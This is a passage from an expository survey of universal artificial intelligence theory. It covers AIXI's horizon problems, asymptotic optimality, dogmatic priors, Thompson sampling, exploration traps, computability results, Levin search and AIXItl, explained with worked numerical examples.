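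An agent that plans for an infinite future may put off its reward forever. Hutter gives the example of an agent that may take $n^2$ days of holiday after every $n$ days of uninterrupted work, and receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would earn it only 72. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The longer the agent expects to live, the later it should stop working, so an agent with no last day never stops and earns nothing, the worst possible result.

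Ignorance of the environment does not cause this failure, because an agent that knows the environment perfectly makes the same mistake. Maximising the average reward per cycle instead of the total does not solve the problem. The average over infinitely many cycles stays the same even if the agent wastes its first thousand or million cycles, so the agent has no reason to start doing well at any particular time.

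Legg and Hutter's measure needs no discount because it includes only environments whose total reward is at most 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time. The limit on total reward is an extra condition, and it excludes an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle.

In 2003, Hutter did not know whether the horizon $m$ would become a central problem for every planning system or was a minor detail, as long as it was very large and easy to describe (he suggested $2^{2^{16}}$). More than twenty years later, *From AGI to ASI* says there is still no unique best way to weigh near rewards against distant ones when a task has no fixed end, so the designer has to choose a discounting scheme.

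## 2005 to 2020: what can be guaranteed in an unknown environment

With unlimited computing power, AIXI can work out everything its beliefs imply before it acts, but this doesn't help if the beliefs are wrong and the first action is irreversible. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with an example from Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, α and β. In world 1, an agent that starts with α receives a reward of 0 in every cycle, and one that starts with β receives 1 in every cycle, whatever it does later. World 2 is the same with the labels swapped. Leike measures an agent's loss by its regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus the agent's own. After $m$ cycles, the regret is:

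| First action | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α | $m$ | 0 |
| β | 0 | $m$ |
| Toss a fair coin | $m/2$ | $m/2$ |

No policy does well in both worlds, because the agent has no evidence about the buttons until it presses one. A search algorithm in unfamiliar territory has the same problem at a fork where one path is a dead end. Changing the odds of the coin lowers regret in one world and raises it by the same amount in the other, since the two regrets always add up to $m$.

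Solomonoff's theorem still holds here. After one press, the agent knows which world it is in and predicts every later reward correctly, so its total prediction error is finite. But those rewards may all be 0.

Researchers usually call a class of environments learnable if a single agent's regret grows more slowly than $m$ in all of them, so that its average loss per cycle goes to zero. The class of all computable environments contains both worlds, so it is not learnable in this sense, and any guarantee for AIXI or its rivals has to be weaker.

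### Pareto optimality

Hutter had proved one such guarantee, that AIXI is Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments as large as AIXI's.

No policy B is better than a different policy A in this sense. Because the two policies differ, there is a history after which A takes some action α and B takes another action. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is α, and 0 forever otherwise. A gets more reward than B in this environment. A program for the environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if A is not.

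Every policy has "buddy environments" of this kind, so every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that never acts. The original proof covered deterministic policies, and Leike's thesis extends it to stochastic ones.

### Performing well in the long run

Another approach is to forgive early mistakes and require only that the agent eventually does well. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ from history $h$ onward, on a scale where a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the highest value that any policy could have from there. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

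$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $h_t$ is its history up to cycle $t$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first $n$ cycles goes to zero as $n$ grows. An agent that presses a bad button in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes, but only 20 in the first million cycles. It can satisfy the weak definition but not the strong one.

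Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. In the example of the two worlds, every policy earns 0 after the agent presses the wrong button, so the difference is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for any learning agent in an environment with traps.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. His argument applies to every agent that maximises its expected reward under a fixed prior over all computable environments.

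Suppose a "stay" button always gives a reward of 1/2, and an "explore" button starts a stretch with no reward. This stretch gets longer as the agent gets older, until it covers almost all of the future the agent cares about. Call this environment $\mu$, with a prior weight of 1/1000. If $\mu$ is the true environment, the agent never sees evidence against it, so the probability it assigns to $\mu$ never falls below 1/1000. The agent can therefore always expect at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{1000} = \tfrac1{2000}$ from pressing "stay".

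If the agent explored infinitely often, its predictions about the results of its own behaviour would become accurate, as Solomonoff's do, so it would eventually expect less than 1/2000 from exploring. But then it would press "stay" instead. It can therefore explore only finitely often.

A second environment is identical to $\mu$ until after the agent's last exploration, and from then on the "explore" button gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The agent keeps pressing "stay" and sees exactly what it would see in $\mu$, so it never discovers the difference, even though its prior includes the second environment. It receives 1/2 per cycle forever when it could receive 1. Orseau called this the good enough effect.

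### Which agents could do better?

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could succeed where AIXI fails. They considered deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results.

No agent can be strongly optimal. Suppose pressing "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each one would keep its value well below 1/2. Say that after cycle $T$ it never makes a run long enough to cover a quarter of its discounted future. The class also contains an environment in which, after such a run later than cycle $T$, every further "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent never finds this reward, so its value there is at most 1/2, while a policy of always pressing "down" has a value of at least 3/4.

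A computable agent can't even satisfy the weak definition. For any such agent, there is an environment that runs the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for whichever action the program doesn't choose. The agent gets no reward, though it could have gotten 1 in every cycle. Putnam used the same trick against computable predictors. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such an environment has to be about as complex as the agent, and that the world generally doesn't seem so hostile. But if the environment contains another learner, the two could end up in an arms race.

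Some agents are also too far-sighted to meet even the weak definition. If the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. To rule out a hidden reward, it then has to explore repeatedly, each time for about as long as it has already run. Each of these explorations lowers its average by a fixed fraction.

With a constant discount factor, however, Lattimore and Hutter could construct a weakly optimal agent. The agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally plans with the first one that fits its history. If the list runs from simple to complex, this is close to Potapov and Rodionov's agent, which plans with the shortest program. Lattimore and Hutter add random exploration. In cycle $n$, with probability $1/n$, the agent begins a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. It explores for only about a hundred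 of its first million cycles, so exploring hardly affects its average reward. But the bursts never stop, and they keep getting longer. If a wrong model keeps making the agent miss reward, the random actions in some burst will eventually match the right policy for long enough to refute the model.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose that only one sequence of 20 presses on two buttons would refute the wrong model. A random burst begins with that sequence about once in a million tries, and the expected number of bursts by cycle $n$ is only about $\ln n$. The expected number of bursts that begin with the right sequence therefore doesn't reach one until $n$ has about 455,000 digits. Lattimore and Hutter remark that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

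Leike points out that the impossibility of strong optimality applies only to deterministic policies. A deterministic agent either explores in a given cycle or doesn't, while a randomised one can keep exploring forever as its probability of exploring shrinks towards zero. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used randomised exploration to design Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects exploring to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. With probability 1, Inq's value approaches the optimum in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, provided that its horizon is bounded.

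### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent explores for a while, but Leike and Hutter found that AIXI may never explore at all if its prior is badly chosen. For almost any policy, they could construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it.

1. Choose a policy $\pi$ that a program can calculate, and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. For every environment $\nu$ in the original prior $\xi$, construct a twin. The twin behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the agent's first departure onward, the twin gives a reward of 0 forever.
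3. Let $\rho$ be the average of all the twins, each with the weight of its original. The new prior is $\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$.

While the agent follows $\pi$, an environment and its twin give the same responses. No history of obedience can therefore change the odds between the two, and the twins' share of the weight stays at about $1-\varepsilon$ however long the agent lives. Under the new prior, following $\pi$ has the same expected value as under the old one, $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most

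$$\varepsilon \times 1 + (1-\varepsilon)\times 0 = \varepsilon.$$

AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.1 in every cycle and the right button gives 1, $\pi$ is "always press left", and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. AIXI values the left button at about 0.1 once it has learned that button's reward, and the right button at no more than 0.01, so it presses left forever. Its predictions about its own experience are all correct, but because it never presses right, it never discovers that the punishment does not exist.

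The new prior still gives every environment a positive weight, and it comes from a universal machine. Each ordinary program is only 7 bits longer on that machine than before, because $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. Switching to this machine would add at most 7 bits to the loss of Solomonoff's predictor over an endless sequence, whereas AIXI loses 0.9 in every cycle. The invariance theorem makes the choice of machine fairly harmless for prediction in the long run, but it has no counterpart for AIXI.

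The same method works in more familiar tasks. Suppose AIXI has to predict the bits of a simple sequence and receives 1 for each correct guess. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, a prior that is dogmatic about $\pi$ keeps AIXI's average reward at 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. The method fails if AIXI considers only the next reward, because AIXI then learns to expect no reward from following $\pi$ on the bits that $\pi$ gets wrong and loses nothing by guessing differently.

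A second construction makes all actions look equally good. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. Before running each environment program, the machine reads a string of random bits that determine which of the agent's first $m$ actions to flip. Each of these actions is equally likely to be flipped or left unchanged, so an agent with a horizon of $m$ has no reason to prefer any policy.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same kind of prior, so it has the same weakness. Leike shows that an AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores just below the maximum under some universal prior. He concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of prior.

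One can object that nobody would choose such a prior. On an ordinary machine, the programs for the twins must include a description of $\pi$, which makes them longer than the originals and gives them little weight when $\pi$ is complicated. The construction doesn't prove that AIXI would be dogmatic on a machine that someone might reasonably pick, but there is no proof that it wouldn't be, and no agreed definition of a reasonable machine. One could require that the machine and some reference machine have short interpreters for each other, but then the choice of reference machine needs a justification. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the probabilities he was looking for do not exist.

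Bayesian agents still have a guarantee in some smaller classes of environments. Hutter proved that such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its prior contains only finite Markov decision processes in which it can always return to any state, and if its effective horizon grows without limit. The agent can then explore everything again without losing much, because exploration takes up a shrinking share of its effective horizon.

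### Thompson sampling

AIXI keeps its initial bias because it explores only when it expects exploration to pay. Thompson sampling, a rule that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for problems like the slot machines, makes the agent act on unlikely hypotheses from time to time. In Leike's version, the agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for about one effective horizon.
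3. Update the probabilities and draw again.

Suppose one slot machine always pays 1, and the agent gives a probability of 1/3 to the hypothesis that a second machine always pays 2. This probability stays at 1/3 while the agent plays only the first machine, so it has a one in three chance of switching to the second at each draw. The chance that it hasn't tried the second machine after ten draws is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2 per cent.

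Thompson sampling also escapes the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred is an ordinary environment without the punishment. If the agent draws one in which the right button gives more reward, it presses that button and receives a reward of 1. All the twins predicted 0, so this observation rules them all out at once.

Leike proved that the expected difference between the best value and the agent's value goes to zero in every environment of any countable class, even if the environments involve chance. He explains the result by dividing the environments that the agent might draw into three groups. Some have a best policy that is also nearly best in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others promise more than the true environment offers, and they lose weight when the agent follows their policy and the rewards disappoint it. The rest promise too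 little. The agent may learn nothing from acting on one of these, but whenever it draws from the first group, its rewards turn out higher than they predicted. (His actual proof takes another route, because with chance involved a disappointing reward may just be bad luck.)

This kind of convergence is called asymptotic optimality in mean. It allows infinitely many bad mistakes if their probability goes to zero. Leike shows that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent follows the policy for each sampled environment for a whole horizon, even when it turns out badly. He leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal.

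Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward in the short run. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Over a hundred presses, a Bayesian agent stays with the first button and has a regret of 1. A Thompson sampling agent tries about fifty buttons before it finds the best one, and has a regret of about 50. After that, it gets 0.01 more per press than the Bayesian agent.

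Lattimore's BayesExp is another agent that forces itself to explore. It switches from AIXI's policy to pure information-gathering whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. It is weakly optimal if the horizon doesn't grow too fast. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) showed that optimism also works, but only for finite or compact classes of environments, which are much smaller than AIXI's class.

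These guarantees imply more in environments where mistakes do no lasting damage. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible until cycle $t$ and then switches to the best policy, while another follows the best policy from the start. Leike calls the environment recoverable if the difference between the rewards they can expect after cycle $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting is well-behaved, every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than $m$. The two worlds at the start are not recoverable, and Thompson sampling does no better in them than choosing at random with the prior's probabilities.

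### Exploration and traps

A dogmatic prior gives high probability to environments where departing from a particular policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tests this by departing from the policy. If the prediction is true, the agent receives no reward from then on.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this into a general theorem. For any strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, such as the agent's destruction, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability.

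For any untried course of action, there is a computable environment in which it leads to a higher reward than the agent gets now. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try everything infinitely often, including actions that could destroy it. If each dangerous attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 of them, and that chance falls toward zero as the attempts continue.

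Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated once none of its possible actions can lead to its destruction. This would make no difference to a chess program, but a person or an autopilot that could no longer do anything dangerous would have lost most of its ordinary abilities.

The theorem assumes that no course of action keeps the reward near its maximum of 1 forever. An agent that already receives almost 1 in every cycle has little to gain from exploring, so it could stop. According to Cohen and colleagues, the conclusion holds even without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

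Many researchers avoid the problem by considering only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm that relies on recovering from every mistake may fail catastrophically in a world where some mistakes are permanent, whereas a slightly wrong model of noise usually does only slight harm.

The proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions. The agent is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, and a mentor who doesn't know about a trap can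 lead the agent into it.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will explore until something destroys it. If its prior gives enough weight to the danger, it will avoid a trap, but the same prior may also make it miss a large reward.

### Learning in time to survive

Potapov and Rodionov warned, without proof, that an unbiased universal agent may not learn in time to survive. The two worlds support a stronger form of this claim. No amount of time is enough there, because the agent gets its first evidence about the buttons from the press that settles its future. Time matters when traps have warning signs, because an agent that lives long enough can learn from harmless experience what the signs mean.

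The dogmatic prior also contradicts their claim that enough data will outweigh the difference between the priors of any two universal machines, though they say the amount needed may be extremely large. The claim is true of a predictor, which receives the same data whatever it predicts, but an agent's actions determine what data it gets. An agent that always follows $\pi$ never sees anything that could distinguish an environment from its twin, so more data of the same kind makes no difference.

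Potapov and Rodionov want their agent to be universal, so that every program keeps some weight, but biased towards our world. To create this bias, the designer would choose a machine on which useful prior information about the world has short programs.

A modest bias of this sort could make a large difference. Suppose an agent meets twenty forks, each with one fatal side and no warning. If it has no idea which side is safe, its chance of surviving all twenty is about one in a million. If its prior favours one side of each fork by 7 bits, or 128 to 1, and these odds are accurate, its chance is $(128/129)^{20}$, or about 86 per cent.

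But 7 bits were also enough to keep the dogmatic agent on a reward of 0.1 forever. A bias towards our world helps only if the person who chooses the machine already knows which dangers are real. The designer would then be giving the agent some of the knowledge that an agent in a known environment starts with. Mentee gets such knowledge from its mentor during its life, so the mentor can respond to situations that the designer didn't foresee.

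### Histories that the prior leaves undefined

In the two worlds, each hypothesis specifies the agent's rewards forever. But many programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop printing responses, so the probabilities of the next responses may add up to less than 1, as they do for Solomonoff's predictor. An agent that compares policies has to assign some value to the missing probability.

Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that one can just as naturally interpret it as ignorance, meaning that the program has failed to predict what comes next and anything might happen. They consider every probability distribution that results from dividing the missing probability among possible continuations, and value a policy by its expected reward under the worst of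 them. They do this with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary average.

They give the example of an environment with two buttons, where a reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. The safe button always pays 1. The risky button pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the agent gets paid. Always pressing the safe button is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$. The value of always pressing the risky one depends on how the agent treats the missing part:

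| Treatment of the missing part | Risky button | Safe button |
|---|---|---|
| Death: no further reward | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst (rewards are always 1 or 2) | 4/3 | 1 |
| Ignore it and rescale the remaining probabilities to 1 | 2 | 1 |

On the death reading, the agent presses the safe button. A pessimist who knows that no reward is ever below 1 presses the risky one, because it would keep receiving 1 even in the worst case. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would be 0 forever, and the risky button would again be worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that the pessimistic value equals the usual value for AIXI if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward.

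The readings differ again when rewards can be negative. Death counts as 0, which is better than a future of punishments, so an agent whose rewards are all negative has a reason to seek its own death. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter described such suicidal agents in 2016. A pessimistic agent has no such reason, because it values the missing part as though the worst punishment continued forever.

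The question also arises for agents that don't maximise rewards. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to pursue any goal expressible as a utility, a number for each complete history, as long as later events affect that number less and less. On the death reading, someone must also assign a utility to every history that breaks off. The pessimistic reading doesn't require this, because such a history gets the utility of its worst continuation.

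Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they suggest that one might instead look for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities. Solomonoff proposed the best-known method, which would make the agent in this example ignore the danger.

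## 1973 to 2018: the cost of universal search

An agent with an excellent prior that explores at the right times is still useless if it never finishes calculating its next action. The theorems about AIXI and its rivals don't address this problem, because they measure how many cycles an agent needs to learn, not how many computing steps each cycle takes.

An agent can need little experience to learn a task but a huge amount of computation to do it. Hutter gives the example of an agent that has to read messages encrypted with RSA, a system whose public key is the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the messages. A program that finds them by trying one number after another is very short, so AIXI needs little experience to learn how to decrypt. But with primes of the usual size, that program would run for far longer than anyone could wait.

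### Two searches in one formula

A chess program is given the rules and searches only for good moves. AIXI must also search for the rules. It looks for programs that fit its history and uses all of them to predict where its possible actions would lead.

Suppose an agent has two actions, two possible responses and a horizon of five steps. In a known environment, expectimax examines $4^5 = 1{,}024$ histories. If the environment is unknown and the agent considers every program of 20 bits, there are about a million possible environments. The agent may have to run each program on all 1,024 histories, or about a billion runs in total. Each additional bit of program length doubles this number.

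Hutter calculates that with programs of up to $l$ bits, not knowing the environment multiplies the time for brute-force planning by about $2^l$. He adds that the resulting agent would be useless in practice even if this factor didn't matter. In chess, the result shows only that the agent would outplay brute-force minimax programs, which play very poorly under a reasonable time limit.

Potapov and Rodionov note that no choice of universal machine removes the need to search exhaustively for programs that reproduce the agent's whole history. This history gets longer with every cycle. A chess search would finish given enough time, but the search for programs might not, because some programs run forever without printing the next response.

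### What a computer can approach

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy and then stop. It is limit computable if a program can print a series of estimates that eventually settles on the correct value, even if nobody can tell when it has settled.

For example, the question of whether a program ever stops is limit computable. A second program can run the first one and answer "it runs forever", then change the answer to "it stops" if the first program stops. The answer changes at most once and is right in the end. But the question isn't computable, because no program can always work out how long to wait for a change.

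Whether a program stops on every possible input is a harder question, and it is not even limit computable. To converge on the answer, a machine would need an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program stops on a given input. The machine could then start with the answer "yes", check one input after another, and change its answer to "no" if it found an input on which the program runs forever.

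Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable. Otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it, and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. They continued this work in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), which contains these results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictions | Limit computable, not computable |
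| The same, without programs that stop printing | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| Best action in a known computable environment | Limit computable |
| Nearly best action in a known computable environment | Computable |
| AIXI's action | Not computable, but limit computable with an oracle |
| Nearly best action by AIXI's standard | Limit computable, not computable on some universal machines |

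The exact versions are harder than the approximate ones because of ties. Suppose an agent has two buttons and a rule to press the left one if both are equally good. In a known environment, it can calculate each button's value to any accuracy. It eventually finds out which value is larger if they differ, but if they are equal, it can never rule out a tiny difference. It can choose the left button until the right one proves better, so its choice changes at most once and is limit computable.

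AIXI has only estimates of the two buttons' values, which it may still have to raise or lower. If the values are equal, pressing either button would be fine, but AIXI can't find that out. The higher estimate may keep switching from one button to the other, so AIXI may never settle on a choice.

An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this problem. For instance, it could switch buttons only when the other button's estimate is more than 0.01 higher. Once the estimates have nearly settled, it stops switching, and its choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best. Leike and Hutter show that the permitted loss can shrink towards zero over time, so they don't consider the need to accept a loss very serious.

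Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an infinite horizon causes another difficulty, because it counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Another gives a reward of 0.01 and then nothing more, but the environment never ends. Under the original definition the first button has a value of 0, so the agent presses the second. To apply this definition in general, the agent has to determine which programs keep printing forever, which is as hard as determining whether a program stops on every input.

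Leike and Hutter instead count each reward when it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. If no reward is negative, looking further ahead can only add to this total, which makes it easier to approximate. All the results in the table for agents use this version.

The theorems in both papers are narrower than their stated claim that AIXI is not limit computable. For the original definition, the papers construct a universal machine on which even nearly best actions are not limit computable. For the revised definition, they show that ties can make the best action not limit computable in one constructed environment. They don't show this for AIXI's own mixture of environments.

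They do prove that AIXI isn't computable on any universal machine, with an argument much like Putnam's. If AIXI were computable, some computable environment would give no reward until the agent departed from AIXI's actions, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But this environment would keep a fixed share of the prior, so AIXI would expect more from departing, which contradicts its definition as the agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

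Agents that explore more than AIXI can also be limit computable. Lattimore's BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies for both gathering information and earning reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) replaces these with nearly optimal ones. The resulting agent is limit computable and, like BayesExp, weakly asymptotically optimal.

A limit-computable agent can act at any time on its latest estimate, but there is no bound on how long its estimates take to become good. A theory of practical agents also has to limit the running time.

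### Levin search

Leonid Levin had published a method with such a limit in 1973, for problems where one can recognise a correct solution. For example, one can check the prime factors of a number by multiplying them. Levin search runs all programs at once and gives each program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the time, so shorter programs get more.

One version works in phases, starting with $i = 1$:

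1. Run every program of length $l \le i$ from the beginning for $2^{i-l}$ steps, including the time for checking what it prints.
2. If a program has printed a correct solution, stop.
3. Otherwise, increase $i$ by one and repeat.

No program's code is the beginning of another's, so the shares add up to at most 1. Phase $i$ therefore takes at most $2^i$ steps.

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It gets 512 steps in phase 19, which is too few, and 1,024 in phase 20, which is enough. All twenty phases together take fewer than $2^{21}$ steps, or about 2.1 million. In general, if a program of $l$ bits needs $t$ steps, it finishes in the first phase with $2^{i-l} \ge t$. For that phase, $2^i < 2 \cdot 2^l t$, and all the phases up to it take less than twice as long as the last one, so the total is less than

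$$4 \cdot 2^l \cdot t.$$

(This ignores the cost of switching between programs.)

The search may find a longer program first if it is faster. Suppose a 15-bit program solves the same problem in 10 steps. It gets 16 steps in phase 19, so the search ends after at most about a million steps. In effect, Levin search favors programs with a small value of $l + \log_2 t$, which is about 20 for the first program and 18.3 for the second. The smallest such value for a given solution is its Levin complexity, which, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, takes running time into account.

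The factor $2^l$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If some 10-bit program could factor every number, Levin search would take at most about 4,096 times as long as that program, whether the number had ten digits or a thousand, without anyone needing to know which program it was. But useful programs are much longer than 10 bits, and for a 1,000-bit program the factor is about $10^{301}$.

Levin search also needs a way to check solutions, which AIXI doesn't have. An agent that presses a button and receives a reward of 0.6 can't tell from that reward whether another button would have been better. Hutter's computable agent, AIXI*tl*, therefore requires proofs.

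### AIXI*tl*

The designer of an AIXI*tl* agent limits programs to $l$ bits, the running time of each program to $t$ steps per cycle, and proofs to $l_P$ bits. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate $w$ of the future reward if that program chose the agent's actions from then on.

The agent will follow the program with the highest estimate, so it needs protection from programs that print high numbers without justification. Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimates are never too high. The standard is the program's expected reward under AIXI's universal prior. The agent works as follows:

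1. Go through every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed system of logic, that the estimates of some program are never too high. Keep the programs with such a proof.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs on the history for up to $t$ steps each. If a program prints nothing in time, count its estimate as 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the environment's response, and return to step 3.

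Suppose three programs remain. Two of them choose the left button, with estimates of 0.2 and 0.4, and the third chooses the right button, with an estimate of 0.5. The agent presses the right button because 0.5 is the highest estimate. Hutter calls this a "best vote", because the number of programs that choose an action makes no difference. In the next cycle, another program may have the highest estimate.

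Programs with suitable proofs do exist. A program can approximate the best expected reward from below, just as it can approximate Solomonoff's prior. If it stops early, its estimate may be much too low, but it is easy to prove that the estimate is never too high. With more time, the estimate can come as close to the true value as one likes. A program can also avoid running a slow environment program if it can prove what that program will print. Hutter expects AIXI*tl* to behave more and more like AIXI as all three limits increase.

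There are at most about $2^l$ programs to run for $t$ steps each, so the time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For $l = 100$, the factor is

$$2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}.$$

If each program gets one second, a cycle takes about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years, or nearly three trillion times the age of the universe. A limit of 100 bits is also very restrictive, since it allows only about twelve letters of ordinary text.

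The proof search takes even longer, although the agent does it only once. It takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps for proofs of length $l_P$, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, this is about $10^{307}$ steps. In 2002 Hutter described a related method that avoids the factor $2^l$, but the fixed number of steps it adds at the start is even larger.

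### What the optimality theorem covers

Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program that keeps within the three limits, meaning that in every cycle and for every history, its provable estimate is at least as high as that program's. But higher estimates don't always lead to higher rewards.

A program might choose excellent actions but be unable to justify a high estimate for them in the time available. If a chess program wins nine games in ten but can only justify an estimate of 0.1, while a weaker program can justify 0.3, AIXI*tl* follows the weaker one. Hutter doubts that a complex program can find good actions without some justification, but concedes that the program may be unable to turn this into a suitable estimate in reasonable time. A program's estimates may also be correct but lack a short enough proof.

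Changing programs in the middle of a task can also cause problems, because one program may create a situation that only it can handle. Taking over another player's chess game is difficult in the same way. Hutter thinks this matters less if the task consists of independent episodes, since the agent can change programs between them.

Most importantly, the comparison covers only programs that run for $t$ steps per cycle, while AIXI*tl* runs for about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that another agent with the same computing time as AIXI*tl* would do much better.

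Hutter concludes that he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", though he concedes that this seems only to move the problem to a different level. The reduction shows that a general solution exists if any program within the limits can provide one and justify it. But Newell and Simon thought intelligence consists in choosing well what to compute when computing power is scarce, and AIXI*tl* tries every proof and every program instead of choosing among them.

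Hutter suggests reducing the computation by replacing the exhaustive search for proofs with a more efficient one, or by using a smaller class of environments, as the program MC-AIXI-CTW later did. He also thinks practical agents should start with special-purpose methods for simplifying what they see and do. Potapov and Rodionov want an agent to learn such methods for itself.

### Splitting the history into parts

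In their proposal, the agent divides its history into parts, such as the separate images from a camera. It looks for a short description of each part, and for one program, $S$, which they call a representation, that turns these descriptions back into the original data. For images, $S$ might contain what all the images have in common, such as how edges and surfaces look, while each description specifies what is in one image.

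Let $q_i$ be the description of part $i$, and let $l(\cdot)$ stand for length in bits. If the agent searches for the complete model at once, the number of candidates is about

$$2^{l(S)} \times 2^{l(q_1)} \times \dots \times 2^{l(q_n)}.$$

If it can search for each description separately, the number for a given length of $S$ is only

$$2^{l(S)} \times \big(2^{l(q_1)} + \dots + 2^{l(q_n)}\big).$$

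A combination lock shows why the product becomes a sum. A lock with five dials of ten digits each has 100,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the dials can be solved one at a time, which takes at most 50 tries.

Suppose there are five images, $S$ takes 20 bits, and each description takes 10. The complete model takes 70 bits, so the first search has about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ candidates. The second has $2^{20} \times 5 \times 2^{10}$, or about 5.4 billion candidates.

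One could also model each image separately, without a shared representation. If each model then needs 30 bits, the search has the same 5.4 billion candidates, but the models take 150 bits instead of 70 because each one repeats the information in $S$. The next image would again require searching a billion candidates, whereas an agent that has already learned $S$ needs to search only about a thousand.

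Potapov and Rodionov argue this theoretically, without an experiment, and point out several problems. The designer of an image-recognition system knows that the images are separate, but nobody tells a universal agent where to divide its history. A poor division makes the model longer, because the separate descriptions may repeat information that a single program would need only once. The agent saves computing time but ends up with a more complex model.

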